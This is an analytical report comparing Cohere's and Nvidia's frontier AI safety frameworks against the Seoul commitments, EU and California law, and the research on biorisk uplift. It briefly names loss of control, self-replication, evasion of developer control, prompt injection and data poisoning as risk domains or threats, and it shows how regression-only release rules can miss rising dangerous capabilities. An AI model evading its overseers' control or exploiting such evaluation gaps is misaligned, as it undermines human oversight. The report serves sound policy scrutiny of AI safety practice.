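# Ordinary product harms in the frontier safety frameworks of Cohere and Nvidia

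## What frontier safety frameworks promise and what counts as a severe risk

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The first ones appeared in late 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. Most of these frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage. Typical examples are a model helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, a model making large cyberattacks easier, and a developer losing control of its model.

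Two of the companies listed different risks from the others. Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models for business customers, covered harms such as malware, discriminatory output and insecure code instead of CBRN weapons. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, which also releases AI models, included unlawful discrimination and manipulation alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Biased output, privacy leaks, false information and insecure code are ordinary product harms, which people suffer through everyday use or misuse of an AI product. A framework that covers them may be weaker on severe risk, or it may fairly describe the risks of its company's models. Judging which is the case requires knowing what companies commit to when they publish a framework, and how companies and legislators have defined "severe".

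### How a framework works

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the policies follow the same sequence.

The developer first names its risk domains, the categories of harm it will track. Each domain has a threat model, a plausible path from a model's abilities to the harm. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR reviewed has three domains: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

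For each domain, the developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it must apply stronger safeguards or stop. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help people with only a basic technical background create known threats. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without a human once connected to laboratory equipment.

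Developers describe this kind of help as uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with other tools, such as internet search. Companies have chosen different baselines for this comparison. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft compares its own with whatever is available now, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Under a moving baseline like Microsoft's, many models may each add a little danger without any crossing a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, calls this "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A fixed baseline avoids the problem, but a company that keeps to one may fall behind competitors that use a moving baseline.

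Developers then test their models before release, and many also test during training and after release. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, it ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions. In seven of the twelve policies, developers also say they intend to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, since weak tests can make a dangerous model look safe.

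If a model crosses a threshold, the developer applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights from theft, and others limit what users can get the model to do. The developer then judges the remaining risk, called residual risk. OpenAI's policy bars the release of a model at "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and requires safeguards for a model at "Critical" even during development.

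Companies have been less uniform about the last step, the halt, which gives the other steps their force. In December 2025 METR found safeguards on deployment in all twelve policies, but conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Nine policies also had capability thresholds, and the three without them were those of Cohere, Nvidia and the South Korean firm Naver. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes predefined thresholds as a feature of every safety framework, which is hard to reconcile with METR's count. Where a policy has no capability threshold, an outsider cannot easily tell in advance which test result would oblige the company to act.

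A capability threshold is a proxy for harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast it with a risk threshold, which directly states how much risk is too much. Their example is a limit on how much an AI system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies use them to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

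### The Seoul commitments

Most of the frameworks respond to the same set of commitments, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published on 21 May 2024 during a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen organisations signed at the start. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia joined on 7 February 2025 with Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that day. This was almost nine months after Cohere signed and only days before the deadline for publishing a framework, the AI summit in Paris.

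The signatories' central commitment is to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks", according to the copy of the text in AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents. They agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose those thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close a model is to a breach. They also agree to continue developing and deploying a model only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation can keep the risk below them, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.

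The commitments are voluntary, and they do not define "severe" or name specific risk domains such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, deployment context or other factors, provided that someone can assess whether a model has breached them. Leaving out biological weapons would therefore not by itself break the letter of the text, but a signatory would have to show that the risks it did include were severe and that it had stated the point at which they became intolerable.

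The definition of frontier AI gives signatories even more latitude. It covers highly capable general-purpose AI with a broad range of uses, but only where its abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Every reference to a model in the commitments means frontier AI in this sense. Under a literal reading, a signatory whose best model trails the leaders has few obligations for that model, however widely customers use it, and a model can drop out of scope as competitors advance. The signatories did not specify how far behind a model must be before this happens.

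### What companies had promised in 2023

The emphasis on severe risks was new. Both companies' earlier public promises about AI safety had covered ordinary harms alongside catastrophic ones.

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. A second group followed on 12 September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) has both Cohere and Nvidia in it, with Adobe, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The terms are in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and to give significant attention to five areas where they were relevant to a model's capabilities and use:

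- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lower barriers to making weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as help in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- the effects of tool use and of interaction between systems, including control of physical systems
- the capacity of models to copy themselves
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Discrimination had the same formal standing as weapons in this list. In two further commitments, the companies agreed to report publicly on their models' effects on fairness and bias, and to prioritize research on avoiding discrimination and protecting privacy. The commitments contained no thresholds and no promise to halt, so a company could put all five areas on one list without deciding which of them would justify stopping a release.

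They also differed in scope. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied to generative models more powerful overall than the company's own most advanced model at the time. A developer well behind the leaders therefore still had duties each time it built a model more powerful than its previous best. Under the Seoul definition, the comparison is with the best models from any developer.

Canada's government focused less on catastrophic risk. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, announced a voluntary code for advanced generative AI on 27 September 2023, in the news release *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (2023). Cohere signed both this code and the American commitments, as The Logic reported in *Cohere, Ada, OpenText sign on to Ottawa's voluntary code for generative AI*. The Government of Canada's (2023) list of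 46 signatories to the code includes Cohere but not Nvidia.

The Canadian code has six aims: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight, and validity and robustness. Signatories who develop systems agree to check training data for potential biases, test for biased output before release, assess the risk of malicious use, and keep a database of incidents. The preamble lists risks to health and safety, bias, loss of privacy, and deception on a scale that could damage courts and elections, but it does not mention weapons of mass destruction.

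The code places more duties on developers whose systems are more widely available. For example, every developer of an advanced system has to test for bias, but only developers of systems available for public use have to arrange third-party audits before release. According to the preamble, this is because an organisation that adapts a system for a specific purpose, such as managing corporate knowledge or serving customers, generally faces a narrower range of risks. Under a frontier framework, duties instead grow as a model becomes more capable. A highly capable model that only vetted businesses can use can therefore carry more duties than a modest one that anyone can download under a frontier framework, but fewer under the code.

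The Seoul signatories reaffirmed most of the 2023 American commitments in similar words, but the emphasis moved away from societal risks. In 2023 companies agreed to red-team for "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns"; in 2024 they agreed to red-team for "severe and novel threats". The Seoul text kept the duty to report on capabilities and limitations but dropped its clause about fairness and bias. It also kept research on societal risks, without the earlier mention of discrimination and privacy. Societal risk became one of several best practices, separate from the thresholds and the commitment to halt, and the signatories did not agree to build their frameworks around it.

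### Why developers keep a separate framework

The Frontier Model Forum gives the fullest account of why the largest developers split the work in this way. Its June 2025 report covered six members, all of which had frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the forum, many developers already have a general policy for managing a broad range of AI risks, and the frontier framework adds scrutiny for the few that ordinary risk management may not handle adequately. On this view, the general policy still covers any risk that the framework omits.

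The forum considers a risk suited to the upper layer if it meets four conditions. The model must increase risk beyond what a similarly effective existing tool, such as a search engine, would allow. The possible harm must be severe and large in scale. There must be a credible path to the harm, though it need not be likely. Finally, the harm could happen suddenly or be irreversible, so the developer may have no time to react once it begins.

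A model that helps an employer sort job applications might mark down women. Across many employers, this harm could be widespread, but it accumulates decision by decision, and the employer or the developer can measure it, correct the model and compensate at least some of the applicants. If a model helps someone release a contagious pathogen, correcting the model afterwards does not help the people already infected. This difference in timing explains why frontier frameworks set thresholds in advance and include halts, while companies can handle many ordinary harms through testing, monitoring and repair. It does not make ordinary harms less deserving of attention, and the forum does not claim that it does.

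The forum adds that sorting risks by severity lets a company put its resources where the likelihood and possible impact are greatest. It also says that governments across jurisdictions generally acknowledge these extreme risks, whereas culture may shape how people perceive other AI risks. That claim is plausible for biological weapons but less persuasive as a reason to leave out unlawful discrimination, since many countries prohibit discrimination in hiring and lending and a developer could take its standard from those laws.

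The forum describes a consensus around three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a system that acts against human intentions or rapidly improves itself. Each member's framework covers at least two of them. The list can be revised, and the four features also serve as a test for new domains.

This is good evidence of how developers reason but weak evidence that their reasoning is right, because they are describing their own practice. Leaving ordinary harms out of a frontier framework is safe only if a working general policy covers them, and the forum attributes such policies to "many" developers, not all. A company that writes a single document for both kinds of harm can use it as a general policy, but it still has to show where the most severe risks get extra scrutiny.

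Some researchers draw the boundary differently from the forum. The introduction to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists biased outputs that heighten inequality, along with offensive cyber capabilities and deceptive content, as examples of the significant safety risks of frontier AI. A company that counts discrimination among frontier risks therefore has some support in the research literature, though including bias in a broad list is not an argument for applying the same thresholds and halts to it.

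### Definitions in law

Since 2025, two bodies of law have given some of these terms a legal meaning. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which it defines as risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss for a risk to qualify.

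Providers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate compliance. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind its safety and security chapter. Signatories must identify and analyse systemic risks and decide whether each one is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, they must apply mitigations and start the assessment again. They must also define measurable tiers of model capability for each risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

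Risks enter this process by two routes. Four "specified" systemic risks are compulsory for every signatory, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, CSET, explains in its summary of the chapter:

- CBRN: a model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or more damaging
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
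- cyber offence: a model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation: a model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through the targeting of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The other route is a search for further risks. Signatories list risks that could stem from their model and be systemic. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), these range from major accidents and threats to critical sectors, to harm to democratic processes. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights. The EU's Charter includes rights to non-discrimination and the protection of personal data, so ordinary product harms can be covered this way, but only if the provider finds that they meet the definition of systemic risk. Weapons and cyberattacks are covered without such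 a finding, a difference in treatment that critics disputed while the Code was in draft.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrower definition with numbers in it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

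- it provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user

Large frontier developers must publish a framework, and the clause that METR reproduces requires them to describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, including its affiliates. Information that a model gives out does not count towards catastrophic risk if it is already publicly available in substantially similar form. This test resembles the forum's comparison with existing tools.

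California's threshold for catastrophic risk, set in SB 53, is low by the standards of emergency planning. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, defines a catastrophic event as one that kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. But SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which excludes most ordinary harms, whatever their total. Ten thousand unfair loan decisions, spread over two years and many banks, would not qualify even if the combined losses passed a billion dollars. The EU definition includes reach and spread, so accumulated harm of this kind might qualify there.

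False information can count as a severe risk under the EU's rules, which list large-scale manipulation as one of four specified risks, but SB 53's three risks do not include such manipulation. A chatbot that gives a customer a wrong answer about a refund meets neither definition of severe risk. Among the ordinary harms, disinformation is therefore the strongest candidate for inclusion in a frontier framework, provided that the concern is a campaign aimed at a population and not routine error.

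Insecure code needs the same care, because it is easily grouped under "cyber" with a model's offensive ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities in other people's software. A coding assistant that leaves a vulnerability in a company's software has made a faulty product. A developer can reduce such faults by making its model a better programmer, but the same improvement may also increase the model's offensive ability.

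## Cohere's framework: ordinary harms in place of catastrophic ones

Cohere (2025) announced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025 and presented it as part of several industry commitments, including those from Seoul. It called the 19-page document version 1.0 and promised updates, but seems to have published none. Cohere's announcement page still describes the framework as the first published version. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company policies, listed revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but none by Cohere.

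Cohere's customers are businesses and governments, which use its language models for tasks such as customer support, analysing legal agreements and searching financial records. They can run the models on their own servers or in a private cloud, where Cohere cannot see their data or computing systems. Cohere argues that its risks therefore differ from those of consumer chatbots, and many of the framework's judgements depend on that argument.

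### Three principles and two categories of risk

Cohere's approach has three principles. The first, "evidenced risks", is to concentrate on real-world risks that are "known, measured, or observable", and Cohere chooses which risks to include in the framework largely on this basis. The second, "assessed in context", is to judge each risk in the setting where Cohere or its customers use the model, which is how Cohere ranks the risks. The third, "holistically managed", is to build safety and security into every stage of development, from collecting data to maintaining a model after release.

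Cohere sorts the risks from its models into two categories. One is malicious use, such as generating content that helps with cybercrime or child sexual exploitation. The other is harmful output in ordinary use, such as an inaccurate answer that hurts a person or a group. Help with a biological weapon would count as malicious use, so the categories themselves do not exclude it. Loss of control fits neither category well, since it requires no malicious user and involves more than a bad answer.

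The exclusion begins when Cohere fills these categories, because it focuses on risks that are likely to occur, given the tasks that language models do well and the limitations in how they work. Cohere calls both the tasks and the limitations "model capabilities". Most frontier frameworks track what a model does well, but many of Cohere's examples come from things that models do badly. If groups of people are missing from the training data, or appear in it only through outdated stereotypes, the model may treat them unfairly. If the model uses context poorly, it may give wrong answers. Such harms tend to shrink as a developer improves the model.

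Cohere keeps a separate list of threats to its systems, drawn from its own threat modelling and from public catalogues of attacks on AI. The list includes data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. It also includes "excessive agency", a security term for giving an AI system more freedom to act than its task requires, which is the closest the framework comes to addressing loss of control. Security is the most detailed part of the framework. Cohere describes access controls, monitoring, penetration tests and a bug bounty programme, and it restricts staff access to unreleased model weights more tightly than access to its other systems. Protecting weights from theft is also a standard safeguard in frameworks built around catastrophic risk.

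### The harm table

Cohere illustrates its method with four possible harms, each in a specific business setting. It rates how likely each harm is in that setting and how severe it would be.

| Harm | Cohere's example | Intent | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | A model summarises résumés for managers who are hiring | Unintentional | High | High |
| Insecure code | A model writes code for developers who manage a company's private data | Unintentional | Medium to high | Medium to high |
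| Child sexual abuse material | A user asks a writing assistant for stories that contain it | Malicious | Low | Very high |
| Malware | A user asks a model for code that could spread malware | Malicious | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates discrimination high in both likelihood and severity. It bases the likelihood rating on the large body of research about this harm. It bases the severity rating on the loss of a job opportunity for one applicant and, at scale, on the damage to whole groups. The severity of insecure code depends on the flaw and on the data handled by the company using the code. A serious flaw could expose that company to cyberattacks that affect individuals and society.

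Cohere rates the likelihood of both malicious harms as "low in enterprise contexts" because companies typically control how staff may use internal systems. An employee who asks a work assistant for malware is breaking company rules on a company system, and risks getting caught. The rating therefore depends more on who uses the model and where than on the model itself. Cohere accepts that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

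This is reasonable for an employee using an internal tool, but Cohere also lists customer support and answering questions from people outside the customer's organisation among its applications. Rules about internal assets do not bind a member of the public using a support chatbot. Many users also start building applications through Cohere's programming interface (API) before moving to more advanced arrangements, and they may have few controls of their own at that point.

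Cohere watches for malicious prompts where it can see how people use its models, and it revokes access for accounts that abuse the models. It cannot do this on a customer's private servers, so it works with those customers to make sure they understand that monitoring is their responsibility. The low ratings thus depend partly on controls that Cohere cannot check for itself.

Using typical controls to estimate rare and extreme misuse has another problem. If most companies supervise their staff well, the average rate of misuse will be low, which is useful to know when each incident does limited harm. But when a single user could cause thousands of deaths, the worst-supervised customer matters more than the average one.

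The context principle alone cannot explain why biological weapons are missing from the table. Cohere included child sexual abuse material despite its low likelihood because the harm to children is so severe. For the same reason, it could have added a row for help with a biological weapon, with a low likelihood and a very high severity. Cohere calls the table illustrative, so a missing row alone proves little, but it explains elsewhere in the framework that it left such risks out deliberately, a decision based on the evidence principle.

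### Why Cohere sets catastrophic risks aside

Cohere gives its reasons in the part of the framework about assurance, the tests and checks that show whether safeguards work. It describes setting thresholds for capabilities such as autonomous research or help with biological attacks as one approach within the industry, but focuses on risks that people can measure or observe today. Cohere was blunter in its announcement: "We are not focused on speculative risks".

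Cohere agrees that long-term risks deserve consideration but makes three objections to the research on them:

- The studies are immature. Their methods are undeveloped or hard to inspect, and many lack a clear account of how a model's ability would lead to real harm.
- Research on biological risk stops at access to information and leaves out the later steps that an attacker would have to complete.
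- Researchers have not systematically compared language models with other sources of information, such as the internet.

All three objections concern the quality of the evidence, and none shows that the danger is small. A risk that researchers cannot yet measure well may be lower or higher than people fear. Cohere leaves the risk out of its framework until the methods improve, whereas a developer worried about irreversible harm might run imperfect tests in the meantime and allow a wide margin for error.

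The standard of evidence also favours harms that are already common. Researchers can collect thousands of examples of discriminatory output, and Cohere treats the resulting literature as grounds for rating the likelihood of that harm as high. Direct evidence that a model can help cause a pandemic would come only from an actual pandemic, so developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as controlled trials and tests of single steps. A rule that admits only risks that are "known, measured, or observable" could still accommodate such tests, since a model's ability to answer virology questions is measurable, but Cohere does not discuss this possibility.

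In Cohere's favour, a developer may gain little from setting a threshold without a sound test, because the number may look precise without showing whether the model is dangerous. Cohere's customers also already have to deal with discrimination law and data breaches, and a developer that spends its limited testing budget on other risks leaves them with those problems.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. They praised Cohere for an unusually clear process for choosing which risks to prioritise, but found that it does not explain how it decided to exclude CBRN risks and autonomous research, or what would change its mind. Cohere could have set its own threshold for reconsidering, for example by promising to add biological risk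 if a controlled study found that a model helped novices significantly more than internet search did.

### The paper behind the argument

Cohere links its passage on biological risk to a single paper, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). Three of the paper's thirteen authors worked for Cohere or its research lab, Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs): Aidan Peppin, the first author; Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere; and Sara Hooker, the last author, who led the lab. Two others came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that also reviewed Cohere's framework. The remaining eight were at Stanford, MIT, Cambridge, Princeton, Ashoka University and Mistral AI, another model developer.

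Cohere is therefore relying on a paper that its staff helped write, and it does not mention this in the framework. This is a reason to check how Cohere uses the paper, but not to dismiss the findings. Most of its authors worked elsewhere, and it later appeared in the proceedings of FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

Peppin and colleagues examined two ways AI might increase biological risk. In one, a language model helps someone find information and plan an attack. In the other, a specialised biological tool, such as a model that predicts protein structures, helps someone design a more dangerous biological agent. They reviewed four studies of the first.

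In the earliest study, three groups of three or four students without scientific training asked chatbots for help in planning an attack. The researchers warned that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, then randomly assigned 45 people to use either the internet alone or the internet with a language model. Experts scored the attack plans, and the groups with a model did not do significantly better. OpenAI tested 100 people, half biology PhDs and half undergraduates, and again found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish the sample size or fully report the statistics.

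Cohere's third objection does not fit these studies well, since three of the four did compare language models with the internet. Cohere could reply that a few small studies are not a systematic comparison, and Peppin and colleagues note that RAND had no group that used a language model without the internet. But Cohere could have made a stronger argument from the existing comparisons, which is that the models of the time added little in the studies with a proper baseline. Even that argument would have supported only a modest conclusion, because small studies can miss a real effect.

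The paper supports the objection about later steps much better. Peppin and colleagues describe a "biorisk chain" that starts with a person's intention and an idea for an attack. The attacker must then turn the idea into biological data, such as a pathogen's genome, and the data into a living agent, before growing, testing and releasing it. Finding information is usually an early step. The later stages require materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which by some estimates only about 30,000 people in the world have. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that linked better information from a language model to success at later stages.

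The same gap makes the evidence less reassuring, because a model that nobody has tested on laboratory work might still help with it. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that models might help people troubleshoot experiments, and they found few studies of this. In their conference version, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) added OpenAI's finding that its deep research system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which met OpenAI's threshold for medium risk. They also cited Anthropic's observation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology benchmarks. Both companies cautioned in different ways that such results alone are limited evidence about whether an attack would succeed, but the evidence had changed within a few months of Cohere's announcement. Later tests have covered more of the laboratory steps that Cohere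 found missing.

The paper and the framework differ most in the conclusions they draw from the evidence. Peppin and colleagues conclude that the language models available at the time did not pose an immediate biological risk, but they decline to draw conclusions about future models. They write that to dismiss AI's potential to increase biological risk "would be irresponsible", and they call for continual assessment of new generations of advanced systems. In the framework, Cohere repeats their criticism of the research but does not promise to carry out such assessments on its own models.

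The paper does contain one argument for leaving a company like Cohere alone. It recommends directing attention towards models built or trained for biology rather than every general-purpose model. According to the paper, language models are unlikely to present a risk if they lack specialised biological data or abilities and cannot interact with the other stages of an attack. A model that summarises contracts may well meet that description, but showing that it does would still require some evidence about what the model can do in biology.

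Finally, the paper covers only biology. Cohere's framework also sets aside radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication, and it cites no research on any of these. The framework does not mention chemical weapons. Even if Peppin and colleagues are right on every point, their findings cannot justify leaving out the other risks.

### The release rule

Cohere requires a model to pass a comprehensive final evaluation of performance and safety before release. It considers the model ready if the results show "no significant regressions" compared with versions it has already launched, and calls this its "bright line" for deciding when a model is acceptable. If tests reveal a regression, Cohere investigates and mitigates it before deployment.

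One of the tests is BOLD, a public benchmark for bias in model-generated text, and Cohere publishes the results. Cohere also creates tests from its own findings. In one exercise, testers changed the wording of a model's safety instructions and looked for cases where the model stopped following them. Cohere turned the data into a robustness evaluation and ran it on later versions, so a weakness found once can become part of the standard that every later model has to meet.

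The rule measures change from one model to the next and sets no absolute level of safety, so a new model can pass with the same safety flaws as an earlier one. Cohere also does not state how large a decline must be to count as significant, or whether a gain on one test can offset a loss on another.

An example shows two consequences. Suppose a developer treats a fall of more than two percentage points as significant. It tests each release for bias but never for help with biological weapons. The numbers below are hypothetical and do not describe any Cohere model.

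| Release | Fair answers on the bias test | Change from previous release | Steps of a dangerous biological task the model can complete (never tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | – | 10% |
| 2 | 93.5% | −1.5 points | 20% |
| 3 | 92.0% | −1.5 points | 35% |
| 4 | 90.5% | −1.5 points | 50% |
| 5 | 89.0% | −1.5 points | 65% |
| 6 | 87.5% | −1.5 points | 80% |

Every release passes because the developer never runs the test that would show the model's dangerous ability rising from 10% to 80%. If it ran the test but recorded the score as general scientific performance, the rise would look like an improvement. A regression rule can catch a growing danger only if the developer tests for it and decides in advance that a higher score is worse.

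Meanwhile, the share of unfair answers grows from 5% to 12.5%, though no single fall is large enough to block a release. If the developer tolerates a fall of up to *t* points per release, the total fall after *n* further releases can reach *n* × *t*. With a tolerance of two points, the score could fall ten points over five further releases. This resembles the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes for moving baselines, except that here the baseline is the developer's own last model.

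Cohere's wording allows a stricter reading that would prevent this drift. The company refers to previously launched "versions" in the plural, says it tracks its red-teaming results over time, and aims to maintain or improve performance and security with each significant release. If it compares a new model with the best earlier one, release 3 in the example would fail, because it scores three points below release 1. A fixed minimum score would also limit the decline. Cohere could adopt either rule without adding catastrophic risks to its framework. Neither rule would reveal the biological ability, which needs its own test.

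The rule has advantages over a distant capability threshold because staff can apply it with existing benchmarks and it covers every significant new version. A developer whose only threshold concerns expert-level help with weapons may release many weaker models without its framework constraining a decision. Under Cohere's rule, a model that is noticeably more biased or less secure than its predecessor should not ship until someone has dealt with the problem. This is a sensible way to keep new releases from worsening the harms in Cohere's table, where the aim is to reduce common faults.

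Cohere's standard is no vaguer than much of what other companies have written. Stelling and colleagues found that developers often define their thresholds with subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and give no measurable conditions. "Significant" has the same weakness, but it refers to a difference between two test results. An outsider who knew the tests and the permitted decline could check Cohere's decision. Without that information, they can compare published scores but cannot tell which result would have stopped the release.

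The rule is much harder to accept as the kind of threshold for severe risks that the Seoul signatories promised. Its condition for delaying a release is a decline from an earlier model, which Cohere does not link to any particular severe outcome. Cohere also does not state when it would stop developing a model. The framework sets no separate limit for malware, which would have been a natural place to start because Cohere rates its severity as high to very high.

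### Who decides, and who reviewed the text

Cohere's chief scientist, with authority delegated by the chief executive, makes the final decision on whether a product is safe and ready for customers. Customers may then run further tests before they launch anything built on the model. Stelling and colleagues commend Cohere for naming a responsible executive but find little other oversight. The framework has no board or management committee for risk, no central risk team and no internal audit.

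It is no longer clear who has the authority to approve a release. BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* reported that in 2025 Phil Blunsom, the former chief scientist, was becoming chief technology officer, and that Joelle Pineau, previously head of Meta's fundamental AI research lab, had joined as chief AI officer to direct research and product development. The authority may have moved with Blunsom, passed to Pineau or gone to a new chief scientist. Version 1.0 names only the post, so it can't be used to identify the person who now holds the authority.

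Researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute gave feedback on the framework before publication. Cohere thanks them but does not report what they recommended or whether they agreed with excluding catastrophic risks, so their involvement is not an endorsement. Two researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute already knew the argument, having written the biorisk paper with Cohere's staff.

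Cohere also commissions independent penetration tests before major releases, and its red-teaming may include outside bodies such as NIST, the American standards agency, and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The penetration tests check whether an intruder could break into the model or the software container that holds it. They do not measure what the model could help a malicious user do, and Cohere does not commit to having its red-teamers test whether the model could help with CBRN weapons.

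## Nvidia's framework: both kinds of harm on one scale

Nvidia's framework covers the catastrophic risks that Cohere set aside and includes discrimination alongside them. It extends a process Nvidia already had for its other AI products, which include robots, vehicle systems and image classifiers. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) explains how Nvidia would apply this process to frontier models.

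Nvidia assesses risk in two stages. During the design phase, a preliminary assessment places each product in one of five categories, and the category determines how much oversight the product gets. A detailed assessment then scores each hazard so that engineers can compare a bias problem with a security problem.

### The preliminary assessment

Nvidia scores a product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. The highest of these scores becomes the product's category. Nvidia gives the following examples and notes that the list is incomplete:

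| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendations, machine translation | API that returns the model's output |
| 2 | Manufacturing, financial services, education, agriculture | Image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning, text generation | Deterministic agent |
| 3 | Healthcare, robotics, transportation, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent |
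| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| 5 | – | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that acts without the user's approval |

Nvidia takes the cautious approach of categorizing a model by its highest score. A general-purpose model with no intended industry, available through an ordinary API, might score 1 for use, 5 for capabilities and 1 for autonomy. Nvidia would put it in category 5, although its average score is 2.3.

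Oversight increases with the category. In categories 1 and 2, engineers only have to document their test results. In category 3, they also document their safeguards, with periodic reviews. Products in categories 4 and 5 need a detailed risk assessment. The head of the business unit must approve those in category 4, and an independent committee must approve those in category 5. Nvidia gives its own AI ethics committee as an example, so "independent" seems to mean independent of the product team, not of the company.

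No intended use scores 5, so even a military application does not by itself require the committee's approval. Because financial services score only 2, a team could release a model for loan decisions without anyone else's approval if the model scored no higher on capabilities and autonomy. The framework includes discrimination but does not guarantee strict oversight of the products most likely to discriminate.

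Molecule discovery scores 3, a score that also requires no approval from outside the engineering team. Peppin and colleagues, whose paper Cohere relies on, recommended paying more attention to models built for biology than to general-purpose models. Some tools for designing molecules would count as models built for biology.

Language models are the hardest to score. Text generation scores 2, a wide variety of "distinct" capabilities scores 4, and a wide variety of "undefined" capabilities scores 5. A chatbot could plausibly fit all three descriptions. Nvidia associates a score of 5 with models that have no clear limits on where and how people will use them, but it gives no test for deciding when a model's capabilities are undefined. That decision determines whether the model needs a committee's approval or only a record of its test results.

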